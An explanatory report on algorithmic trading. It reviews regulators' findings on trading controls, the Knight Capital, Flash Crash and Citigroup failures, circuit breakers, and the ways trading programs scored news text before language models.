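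In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, UK financial firms said that 55 percent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but that only 2 percent were fully autonomous. These figures are a poor guide to share trading because they cover the whole financial industry, including uses such as fraud detection. They also count each use equally, so a system that sends a million orders a day counts as much as one that sorts customers' emails. An algorithm that follows fixed rules may not count as AI, even if it runs with little supervision.

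### What inspectors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the best recent source on how firms carry out these duties. It covered ten principal trading firms, which are firms that trade with their own money, such as HFT firms. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested further data and held meetings.

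All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on their own servers, so an order that breached a limit was stopped before it left the firm's systems. Firms also introduced new algorithms into live trading gradually, often with small pilot trades. Their self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review.

Most of the weaknesses involved people. At some firms, compliance staff did not know enough about algorithmic trading to challenge what the traders were doing, and some had a weak grasp of the pre-trade controls. It was sometimes unclear who was responsible for those controls. Some inventories of algorithms did not record who had permission to run each one. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not have a good understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. Some self-assessments skipped parts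 of RTS 6.

Surveillance for market abuse was also understaffed at some firms, where a handful of people had to investigate a large volume of alerts. Software can generate alerts much faster than a small team can read them, and an unread alert gives little protection while the trading continues.

A firm with these problems could look well supervised on paper. It might have live monitoring, an independent second reviewer and a compliance department, yet the staff in those roles might be unable to tell normal behaviour from a fault. The automatic checks would still work, but the firm would be relying on them more than its documents suggest.

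The review covered only ten firms and started from documents that the firms had written about themselves. The FCA reports its findings using "some", "many" and "most" rather than numbers. The only hint of how serious the shortcomings were comes from the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, which shows that the regulator had used attestations with two of the ten firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has done what was asked.

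### When the New York trading floor closed

The COVID-19 pandemic produced something close to an experiment in what happens to a market when the people leave. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still had traders on a physical floor, working alongside its electronic system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), the NYSE's parent company announced on 18 March 2020 that the floor would close temporarily because several employees had tested positive. Floor trading stopped on 23 March, and electronic trading continued.

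Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor had contributed. They compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which is fully electronic and had no floor to close. They used this method, called difference-in-differences, because the whole market was in turmoil, and comparing only NYSE stocks in the weeks before and after the closure would have mixed the effect of losing the floor with the effect of the turmoil.

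Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of pricing errors (a share's brief departures from its proper price) was 10 on both exchanges before the closure, and 20 on Nasdaq and 20.4 on the NYSE afterwards. The pandemic explains the shared rise of 10. The extra 0.4 on the NYSE, 4 percent of the original level, is the estimated effect of losing the floor.

*Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo, reports that pricing errors rose by an estimated 2 to 6 percent. Spreads also widened relative to the Nasdaq stocks. Both effects are small. If a share's price normally strays by one cent, it would stray by 1.02 to 1.06 cents without the floor. A small investor would never notice, but such amounts add up across a whole exchange.

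The floor partially reopened in two steps, the first on 26 May. Brogaard and colleagues used the differences between the steps to look for the reason behind the effect. Their finding suggests that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. In the press release, Roesch also attributes the effect to floor brokers' judgement, which improves the outcome when clients allow them some latitude in how to fill an order.

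The design removes any shock that hit both groups of stocks equally, but the pandemic affected companies differently, and Nasdaq lists more technology companies. 23 March was also the day the US Federal Reserve announced a large package of emergency support. If that news affected NYSE stocks differently, some of the difference would not be due to the floor. The reopenings help separate the floor's effect from these others because they happened at other times, but they were only partial.

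Some evidence points the other way. *Vestigial Tails?*, a study of the auctions that set each day's closing prices, found that price changes in the NYSE's closing auction were more likely to reverse afterwards than those on Nasdaq, which suggests that the NYSE's closing prices were less accurate. The study traces this to large last-minute imbalances between buyers and sellers. The NYSE let floor brokers enter orders later than anyone else, and they typed in 35 percent of the orders in its closing auction, according to 2019 figures in the study's working paper. The same closure of the floor supports the view that the late orders were to blame.

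Roesch, by contrast, lists auction quality among the things that got worse when the floor closed. The two studies may measure quality differently or look at different auctions, or the floor may have helped prices during the day and harmed them at the close. Whatever the explanation, the closure removed both the people on the floor and the special privileges the exchange gave them. A program would also benefit from late access to an auction, so an effect of the late orders shows little about human judgement.

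The experiment is only indirect evidence about human oversight. The floor traders were trading, with information and discretion that the programs didn't have, rather than supervising algorithms. Their absence made the market slightly less accurate during the day. The experiment did not include the staff who monitor algorithms at banks and HFT firms, many of whom were working from home by then and could still use the kill switch as before.

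## What has happened when automated trading went wrong?

Regulators have reconstructed three failures in enough detail to show what people could see at the time and what they did. In 2012, the fault was in Knight Capital's own software. In the Flash Crash of 2010, programs that were each working as intended combined to cause a collapse. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader typed a number into the wrong box, and automated systems turned the mistake into sales on exchanges in 13 countries.

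### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received parent orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent child orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong with it. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

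The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without end if activated.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and no one did. The flag therefore still started Power Peg on the eighth server instead of the new code.

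Between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

In the next 45 minutes, the eighth server received 212 customer orders with the flag. Given an order for 500 Brackwell shares, a working router might have sent five child orders for 100 shares each and then stopped. The faulty server would have kept buying after the first 500. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and in 74 others it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

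Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. The loss did not build up evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Senior staff at Knight saw positions building up when the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and the unwanted positions eventually totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from.

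Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the problem worse because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

So people had enough time to limit the damage, but they spent it trying to find the fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders before anyone understood what was wrong. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could also have stopped them, and the repeated execution throttle in EU law is designed to stop this kind of loop. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

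Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its systems could send other erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the 2012 failure, according to NYU School of Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. The settlement was under 3 percent of what the fault had cost.

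### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the SEC jointly investigated the Flash Crash, and their staff published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most of the following account comes from an edited version of the report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Times are New York time.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Selling E-minis is a quick way to protect a portfolio of shares against a general fall in prices. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market that day. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

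At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

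The 9 percent rule works well when high volume means that many investors want to buy, but badly when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 900. If fast traders then resell what they have just bought, volume might reach 20,000 without any new investors, and the algorithm would sell 1,800 in the next minute.

HFT firms had bought some of the early contracts and held about 3,300 more than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. As volume rose, the fund's algorithm sold faster, and the E-mini fell by about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares or index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.

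By 2:45:13 there were few other buyers. In the next 14 seconds high-frequency trading firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

The exchange's software then stopped the fall. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, CME Group, told the US Senate that the E-mini fell 12.75 index points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause at 2:45:28. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new price, and the E-mini stabilised and soon began to recover.

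The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose. Five seconds were therefore enough to end the fall even though the largest seller had not finished. This suggests that some investors were willing to buy at these prices but could not, or would not, act while prices were moving so quickly.

The worst disruption in individual shares came next. Many market makers had set their programs to pause after a large price movement so that people could assess it. When many programs paused at about the same time, people at each firm had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms offered to trade less or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but only in some shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each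 pause was sensible human oversight for the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed much of the market's liquidity.

Some sell orders then had no real buyers, including many stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price falls to a set level. They traded against stub quotes, placeholder offers that market makers post far from the market price because they are required to keep quoting. Shares sold for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from their prices at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 stayed within 10 percent of their earlier price. At the low point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion in market value had briefly disappeared, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.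 The index closed 348 points down.

The fund had 13 minutes before the low point to stop the algorithm, but evidently no one did. No one could have stepped in during the last 15 seconds. Human judgement would probably have been most useful at 2:32, when the fund chose an algorithm with no price limit on a day when the market was already under strain.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

Many people at the time thought automated trading had caused the flash crash. Slides for the research paper *The Flash Crash* cite a June 2010 survey in which more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading".

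In the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that traded often but never built up a large position, and called the most active of these High Frequency Traders. They then compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. This relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days for High Frequency Traders, but it changed for the slower group, which they called Market Makers.

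They also found that the combined holdings of both groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, far less than the selling. According to the official findings, longer-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45 while others bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000. Without it, sales would have been smaller than purchases, although some of the buyers may have come only because the price had fallen.

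In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that HFT firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In their account, the selling pressure came from elsewhere, and the HFT firms made it worse by trading as they usually did. This means the firms did not panic, but a trader that never holds much and quickly resells what it buys can't absorb a large sale on any day.

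Researchers still disagree about the fund's role. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Nanex, a market data company, which argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. If so, the algorithm would have been a much less aggressive seller than the official account suggests. But Kirilenko and colleagues also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash, which could have been another cause.

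### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

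The trader did check the total. But a data feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price of a unit and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. A second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

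| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended more after selling began | $163 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped most of the order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times what the trader had intended. The execution algorithm targeted the volume-weighted average price, so it spread the sales over the day. It sold about $100 million a minute and would have continued, since $24.6 billion of orders could still be executed. Spreading the sales limited the damage, because an algorithm set to sell everything at once would have sent far more to the exchanges before anyone noticed. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over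 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The monitoring teams did not catch the error. The desk that normally watched these orders had handed the work to another desk at 8:48 because of scheduled leave. The replacement desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff noticed the market falling and called other trading desks to find out why, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own order. A separate risk team used software that hid most of the relevant alerts. The team e-mailed the replacement desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the selling had stopped, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

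The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk report showed a negative position that was growing quickly instead of the large positive one the trader expected. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. If the order had kept running at the same pace until the risk team's e-mail, Citigroup would have sold about $3.5 billion.

A hard block on the total value of a basket of shares would have stopped the order before it left the first system. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. The bank had also loosened another control, which suspended selling in a share once its price had moved too far, by raising the threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the turmoil of March 2020. It did not review the threshold again until after the error.

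*Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking regulator, adds that Citigroup tested its systems individually but not how an order moved through several of them. The regulator, which had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, fined Citigroup £33.9 million. The FCA fined the firm another £27.8 million, and both fines were set after a 30 percent discount for settling. In Germany, BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a further fine of nearly €13 million, which Zawya linked to the same error. Unlike Knight's penalty, the British fines alone exceeded the trading loss.

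### Pausing a share or a whole market

Better internal controls could have stopped the orders at Knight and Citigroup, because nobody at either firm wanted those orders placed. Such controls would have helped less in the Flash Crash, where each firm's orders could look reasonable when viewed alone. Exchanges therefore also have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading after a large price movement.

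The Flash Crash came close to triggering the US market-wide circuit breakers in force in 2010 but did not, because they required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow. Under the present rules, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

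After the Flash Crash, the SEC also approved circuit breakers for individual shares. At first, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Limit up-limit down later replaced this rule. It blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. With a band of 5 percent around $41, a stop-loss order could no longer sell Brackwell for a cent. If bad news had cut its value to $36, the price could still get there, but only after at least one pause.

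The market-wide rules had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Pauses in individual shares were also much more frequent than usual. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the market-wide halts had worked as intended and helped calm trading without causing harm. However, the exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and no one can observe what would have happened without the halts.

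Unlike the five-second pause in 2010, the halts did not reverse the falls. The index closed 9.5 percent down on 12 March and 12 percent down on 16 March. The results probably differed because the falls had different causes. In 2010 no news justified the last part of the fall, so prices recovered once buyers had time to return. In 2020 investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less. A 15-minute halt can help traders find each other and check their data, but it could not change those reasons. Some economists also worry that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it.

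In April 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 lost more than 10 percent over two days without setting off a market-wide halt. The rules measure each day's fall from the previous day's close, and neither day's fall reached the 7 percent needed for a halt. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre, not a faulty trading algorithm, stopped futures trading at CME for about ten hours, including trading in the E-mini. There seem to be no official findings yet on a share-trading failure in 2025 or 2026 comparable to Knight's or Citigroup's. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the findings on Knight took 14 months and those on Citigroup took two years.

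### What automation does on ordinary days

The Knight, Citigroup and Flash Crash cases are known because trading went badly wrong, so they provide little evidence about the effect of automated trading on a normal day. Comparing shares traded heavily by algorithms with other shares would not establish that effect either, because firms may use algorithms more for shares that are already easy to trade.

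Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld avoided this problem in their 2011 paper *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its published quotes automatically, which made it easier for algorithms to trade there. It introduced the change for some shares earlier than for others. The researchers could therefore use the timetable to separate the effect of more algorithmic trading from the reasons algorithms might favour certain shares. They had no direct record of which orders came from programs, so they estimated algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume.

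Researchers found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, and that quotes contained more information about what shares were worth. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders. If a market maker can revise its offers as soon as news arrives, it is less likely to sell at an outdated price and can keep its bid and offer closer together.

The fastest traders can also make this problem worse for everyone else. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, on the three days before the Flash Crash, if HFT firms were net buyers in a given second, the E-mini's price rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. This fits the theory that the fastest firms buy from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices. In an LSE blog post, they concluded that HFT firms are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers. Both results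 can be true because the 2011 paper measured the overall effect of algorithms on shares in the early 2000s, while Kirilenko and colleagues studied only very active accounts in one futures contract in 2010.

Hendershott and his co-authors also warned that algorithms might be less beneficial in turbulent or falling markets than in the period they studied. The SEC staff's 2020 report to Congress similarly found that studies generally show algorithmic trading improves liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

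For an individual investor, automated trading brings small savings often and, on rare occasions, a large loss. Suppose automation narrows the spread on Brackwell from 2 cents to 1.5. A buyer who pays half the spread saves a quarter of a cent per share, or $17.50 on 7,000 shares. But suppose that during the Flash Crash a stop-loss order had sold the same 7,000 shares for $20 instead of $41. The exchanges would have let that trade stand, because they cancelled only trades at least 60 percent away from the earlier price. The owner would have lost $147,000, as much as the narrower spread would save on 8,400 such purchases.

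## How did trading machines read text before language models?

A market maker's program can revise its quotes after bad news only if it receives the news in a form it can use. Before language models, a trading firm could buy news that a supplier had already turned into numbers and labels, count positive and negative words, or train a statistical classifier on past articles. These three methods overlap, because the supplier also needs a way to turn text into numbers.

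### A number and a company code

Suppose Brackwell earns 52 cents a share in a quarter for which analysts had expected 60. A news agency can send the result to a trading program as a record with labelled fields instead of a sentence: a code for the company, the item "earnings per share" and the value 0.52. The program compares 0.52 with the stored forecast of 0.60 and sells the stock. This works well for news that always comes in the same form, such as earnings and interest rate decisions, but there is no standard field for news such as the loss of a customer.

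Suppliers turned ordinary prose into scores and sold them to traders. Bloomberg, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters offered services to help traders sift the news automatically, according to Bend Bulletin's *Wall Street computers read the news, and trade on it*. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) studied RavenPack, one of the best documented services, in detail. RavenPack's software processed every article on the Dow Jones newswire and sent subscribers the results about 0.3 seconds later. Each company in an article got a relevance score from 0 to 100 and a sentiment score from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). In a report on a takeover, the buyer would get a relevance score of 100 and the bank advising on the deal about 20. RavenPack recommended using only articles with a relevance score of at least 90, and share prices did not react to articles below that level.

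A subscriber might therefore receive the 300-word report on Brackwell as three items: Brackwell, relevance 100, sentiment 25. A program could sell the stock whenever a relevant article has a sentiment score below 30. But the three items would leave out the fact that the customer brought in 30 percent of sales.

### Counting bad words

A program can score a text's sentiment simply by counting the words that appear on a list of negative words and dividing by the total number of words. Many researchers took their list from the Harvard psychosocial dictionary, which has over 2,000 negative words.

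*More Than Words* (Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy, 2008) applied this measure to news about companies. One of its examples is a sentence from a 1999 article in which a consumer group accused Microsoft of overcharging. Five of the sentence's 29 words, or 17.2 percent, are on the list ("alleged", "abuse", "worse", "sternly" and "antitrust"). That puts it among the most negative 1 percent of sentences in the paper's news database, and a human reader would also call it bad news.

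The sentence "Losses were smaller than feared" would relieve a shareholder, but it scores as more negative than the accusation against Microsoft. "Losses" is a negative word and the sentence has only five words, so the score is at least 20 percent. In a 300-word article that one word would matter much less, but it would still push the score in the wrong direction.

| Sentence | What the program counts | What a reader understands |
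|---|---|---|
| "Losses were smaller than feared" | One negative word | Good news, compared with what investors expected |
| "Brackwell did not benefit from higher prices" | One positive word, "benefit" | Bad news |
| "The vice president visited the mine" | Two negative words on the Harvard list, "vice" and "mine" | Nothing good or bad |
| "Profit rose 4 percent", when investors expected 10 | No negative words | Bad news |

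Programmers can partly correct for negation. One common rule cancels a positive word if "no", "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. The rule catches "did not benefit" but misses "hardly benefited". Tetlock gives a harder example in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*. "It is not that the economy is not strong" means the opposite of "No, the economy is not strong", but a program that counts words by category would treat them the same.

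Expectations are a bigger problem because the text often leaves them out. The sentence "Profit rose 4 percent" doesn't show that investors had expected 10 percent. A program can look up analysts' profit forecasts, but nobody publishes forecasts for most of what companies announce.

### Learning from past articles

A statistical classifier doesn't need a ready-made list. People label some past articles as good or bad news, or the programmer labels them by what the share price did next. The program then works out how often each word appears in each group. A common version, naive Bayes, combines these frequencies to judge a new article:

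odds that the news is bad = starting odds × (frequency of word 1 in bad news ÷ its frequency in good news) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

Suppose that, compared with good news, bad news uses "losses" three times as often, "smaller" half as often and "feared" a third as often, and uses "were" and "than" equally often. If the starting odds are even, the odds of bad news are 3 × ½ × ⅓ = ½, or one to two. The classifier therefore puts the probability of bad news at 33 percent and correctly classifies "Losses were smaller than feared" as good news. This works because journalists tend to write "feared" when the outcome was better than expected, so the word is more common in the good-news examples used to train the program.

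The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent of the others. It also ignores word order, so "Brackwell sues Harlow" and "Harlow sues Brackwell" get the same score. Some programs also count pairs of words, which helps with short phrases but requires many more examples.

Werner Antweiler and Murray Frank, and separately Sanjiv Das and Mike Chen, built early programs to reproduce people's ratings of internet messages about shares as "bullish", "neutral" or "bearish". According to Tetlock and colleagues, neither pair found a statistically significant ability to predict the returns of individual shares from these ratings. Tetlock and colleagues preferred to count words from a fixed dictionary, because anyone could repeat the calculation and nobody had to decide which articles were negative. Loughran and McDonald (2021) point out in *Textual Analysis in Finance* that standard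 word lists were not designed for the slang and sarcasm of social media.

### What word counts could predict

In a 2007 study, Tetlock analysed "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column that explained the previous day's share prices. For each column from 1984 to 1999, he counted the words that fell into each of 77 categories in the Harvard dictionary. He combined the categories into the single score that captured the most day-to-day variation. The score mostly reflected words of negativity, weakness, failure and falling, so he called it pessimism. He weighted the categories each year using data from the year before, so the test used only information that a trader could have had at the time.

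When pessimism rose by one standard deviation (a typical day-to-day variation), the Dow Jones index returned 8.1 basis points less the next day. That is $8.10 on a $10,000 portfolio, but more than the index gained on an average day. The index regained 6.8 of the 8.1 basis points over the rest of the week.

If the column had contained new facts about what companies were worth, prices should have stayed down. Because they recovered, Tetlock concluded that the pessimism the program detected reflected investors' mood, or their appetite for risk, which pushed prices down for a few days. The effect was much clearer in the 1990s than in the 1980s.

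He tested a rule that bought the Dow's shares for one day if the column had few negative words and bet against them for one day if it had many. The rule earned 4.4 basis points per trade, or 7.3 percent a year, before costs. It traded about 170 times a year, so a cost of 3 basis points per trade would have cut the annual return by about 5 percentage points. The average cost in Beason and Wahal's more recent records was 7.33 basis points, although index futures can be cheaper to trade than individual shares.

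For the 2008 study, Tetlock and colleagues collected over 350,000 stories about companies in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2004. A higher fraction of negative words predicted lower earnings, even after they allowed for analysts' forecasts and past accounts. This is better evidence that the words carried real information than a price movement would be, because gloomy readers can push down a share price but can hardly change what the company earned last quarter. Negative words predicted earnings and returns best in stories about the company's fundamentals, meaning the business itself.

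Prices took about a day to fully reflect the negative words. A program reading the continuous newswire might therefore have profited, but not one reading the *Wall Street Journal* the next morning. Tetlock and colleagues warned that reasonable trading costs could eliminate the profit from the newswire.

### When "liability" is not bad news

Both studies used a dictionary made for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested it on the 2.5 billion words in 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They judged that 73.8 percent of the words counted as negative using the dictionary are not usually negative in finance. "Tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability" appear in nearly every company's accounts, and "vice" is usually part of the title "vice president".

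Some of these errors could mislead an investor systematically. The word "cancer" counts as negative but is common in the reports of drug companies, including those that make cancer treatments. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" accounted for over a quarter of the words counted as negative. A program using the Harvard list might therefore sell shares in mining companies simply because their reports mention mines.

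Loughran and McDonald made their own list of 2,337 negative words, including "restated", "litigation" and "felony". They made it long partly so that managers could not easily avoid the words on it. They then compared each company's score with its share return, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date. The Harvard score had no statistically significant relationship with returns, but the new one did. By their estimates, a report with one standard deviation more negative words was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower, or 4 to 5 cents on a $41 share.

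A change in the arithmetic helped almost as much as the new list. In the simple count, a few very common words dominate. "Loss" appeared 1.79 million times in the reports, and "aggravates" only ten times. Loughran and McDonald therefore tried a weight that shrinks as a word becomes more common:

weight of a word in a report = (1 + log *n*) ÷ (1 + log *a*) × log(*N* ÷ *d*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears in the report, *a* adjusts for the report's length, *N* is the number of reports and *d* is the number that contain the word. "Loss" appears in more than 90 percent of the reports, so the last term cuts its weight by at least nine tenths. With these weights, the Harvard list predicted returns about as well as the new one, because words like "tax" and "cost" counted for little.

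Even so, the text and all the other variables together explained only about 2.6 percent of the variation in returns. A strategy of buying companies with few negative words and betting against those with many earned no statistically significant profit over the following year. The new list still ignored context, so "Losses were smaller than feared" would score as bad news. "Loss" and "losses" are its two most frequent words and make up 15 percent of its count.

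### Did the scores move real trades?

People read news articles too, so a share price that falls after a negative article does not show that a machine read it. Von Beschwitz and colleagues first compared prices before and after RavenPack's fast service became available in April 2009. The portion of the two-minute price reaction to a relevant article that came within ten seconds rose from 28.4 percent to 35.7 percent. But algorithmic trading was growing anyway, so RavenPack may not have caused the change.

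The researchers used the service's mistakes to make a better comparison. RavenPack later improved its software and ran the new version on articles going back to 2004. The new scores gave a good estimate of which articles had actually been relevant, while the old scores showed what subscribers had received at the time.

Suppose two equally important articles about Brackwell appeared in 2010, and RavenPack's old software recognised the company only in the first. People could read both, but a program that relied on RavenPack would have reacted only to the first. If prices moved faster after articles like the first, the difference should come from RavenPack rather than the news.

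Prices moved faster after articles that RavenPack had marked correctly. Von Beschwitz and colleagues measured how much of the price movement over two minutes came in the first five seconds, too short a time for a person to read an article and trade on it. That share was 1.3 percentage points higher for correctly marked articles, an increase of about a tenth. Trading volume also shifted towards the first five seconds by a similar proportion, and prices moved more strongly in the direction of RavenPack's sentiment score.

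The two groups of articles might still have differed in some hidden way, so the researchers repeated the tests on articles from before April 2009, when traders could not yet have received the scores. They found no significant difference between the groups, which makes it much more likely that the service itself caused the later difference.

Some mistakes went the other way, and the old software marked unimportant articles as highly relevant. Prices at first moved much as they did after important news. After about 30 seconds they began to turn back, and most of the movement had disappeared within two minutes. This fits a story in which programs traded on a wrong score and people then read the article and corrected them. The initial movement was statistically significant, but the reversal was not, perhaps because there were few such articles. The 2015 draft likened these movements to tiny flash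 crashes, whereas the published version by von Beschwitz and colleagues, from 2020, calls them small distortions that traders corrected quickly. (The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013 moved the whole market.)

The effects were small in money terms. A correct relevance mark added about 0.45 basis points to the price movement in the first five seconds, or a fifth of a cent on a $41 share. The average two-minute movement in the direction of the score was 1.92 basis points, or 0.8 cents. A trader who paid half of Brackwell's two-cent spread would have lost money on the average article. The profitable cases were probably the unusually important articles and those where a market maker changed its quotes in time to avoid a loss. The study covers only one supplier, however, and some firms processed news with their own software, so the total effect of machine reading was probably larger.

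RavenPack's effect on prices was stronger in industries where its scores had predicted price movements well over the previous six months, which suggests that subscribers did not trust the scores blindly. Either people adjusted their trading programs to account for the scores' accuracy, or the programs did so automatically.

By reading articles faster, the service made prices react sooner, but it also made shares briefly more expensive to trade. Spreads widened more in the first five seconds after an article that RavenPack had marked correctly. Traders without the scores had reason to offer worse prices for a moment, because whoever wanted to trade with them might already know about the news.

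The market reacted most to RavenPack's scores on press releases. In a 2018 version of their paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for an algorithm to interpret. In the published version, they attribute it to the software's skill at "seeing through" the releases' positive spin. Both explanations could be true, since a company announcing a lawsuit has to mention it, however positive the wording.

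### How far up the information chain?

The older tools handled the headline reasonably well. Any of them could match "Brackwell Pumps" to a company and treat "loses" as a bad sign, and a subscriber to a fast service could have sold within a second, at close to $41. The tools could also score the full news report, but they could not judge how bad losing this customer was.

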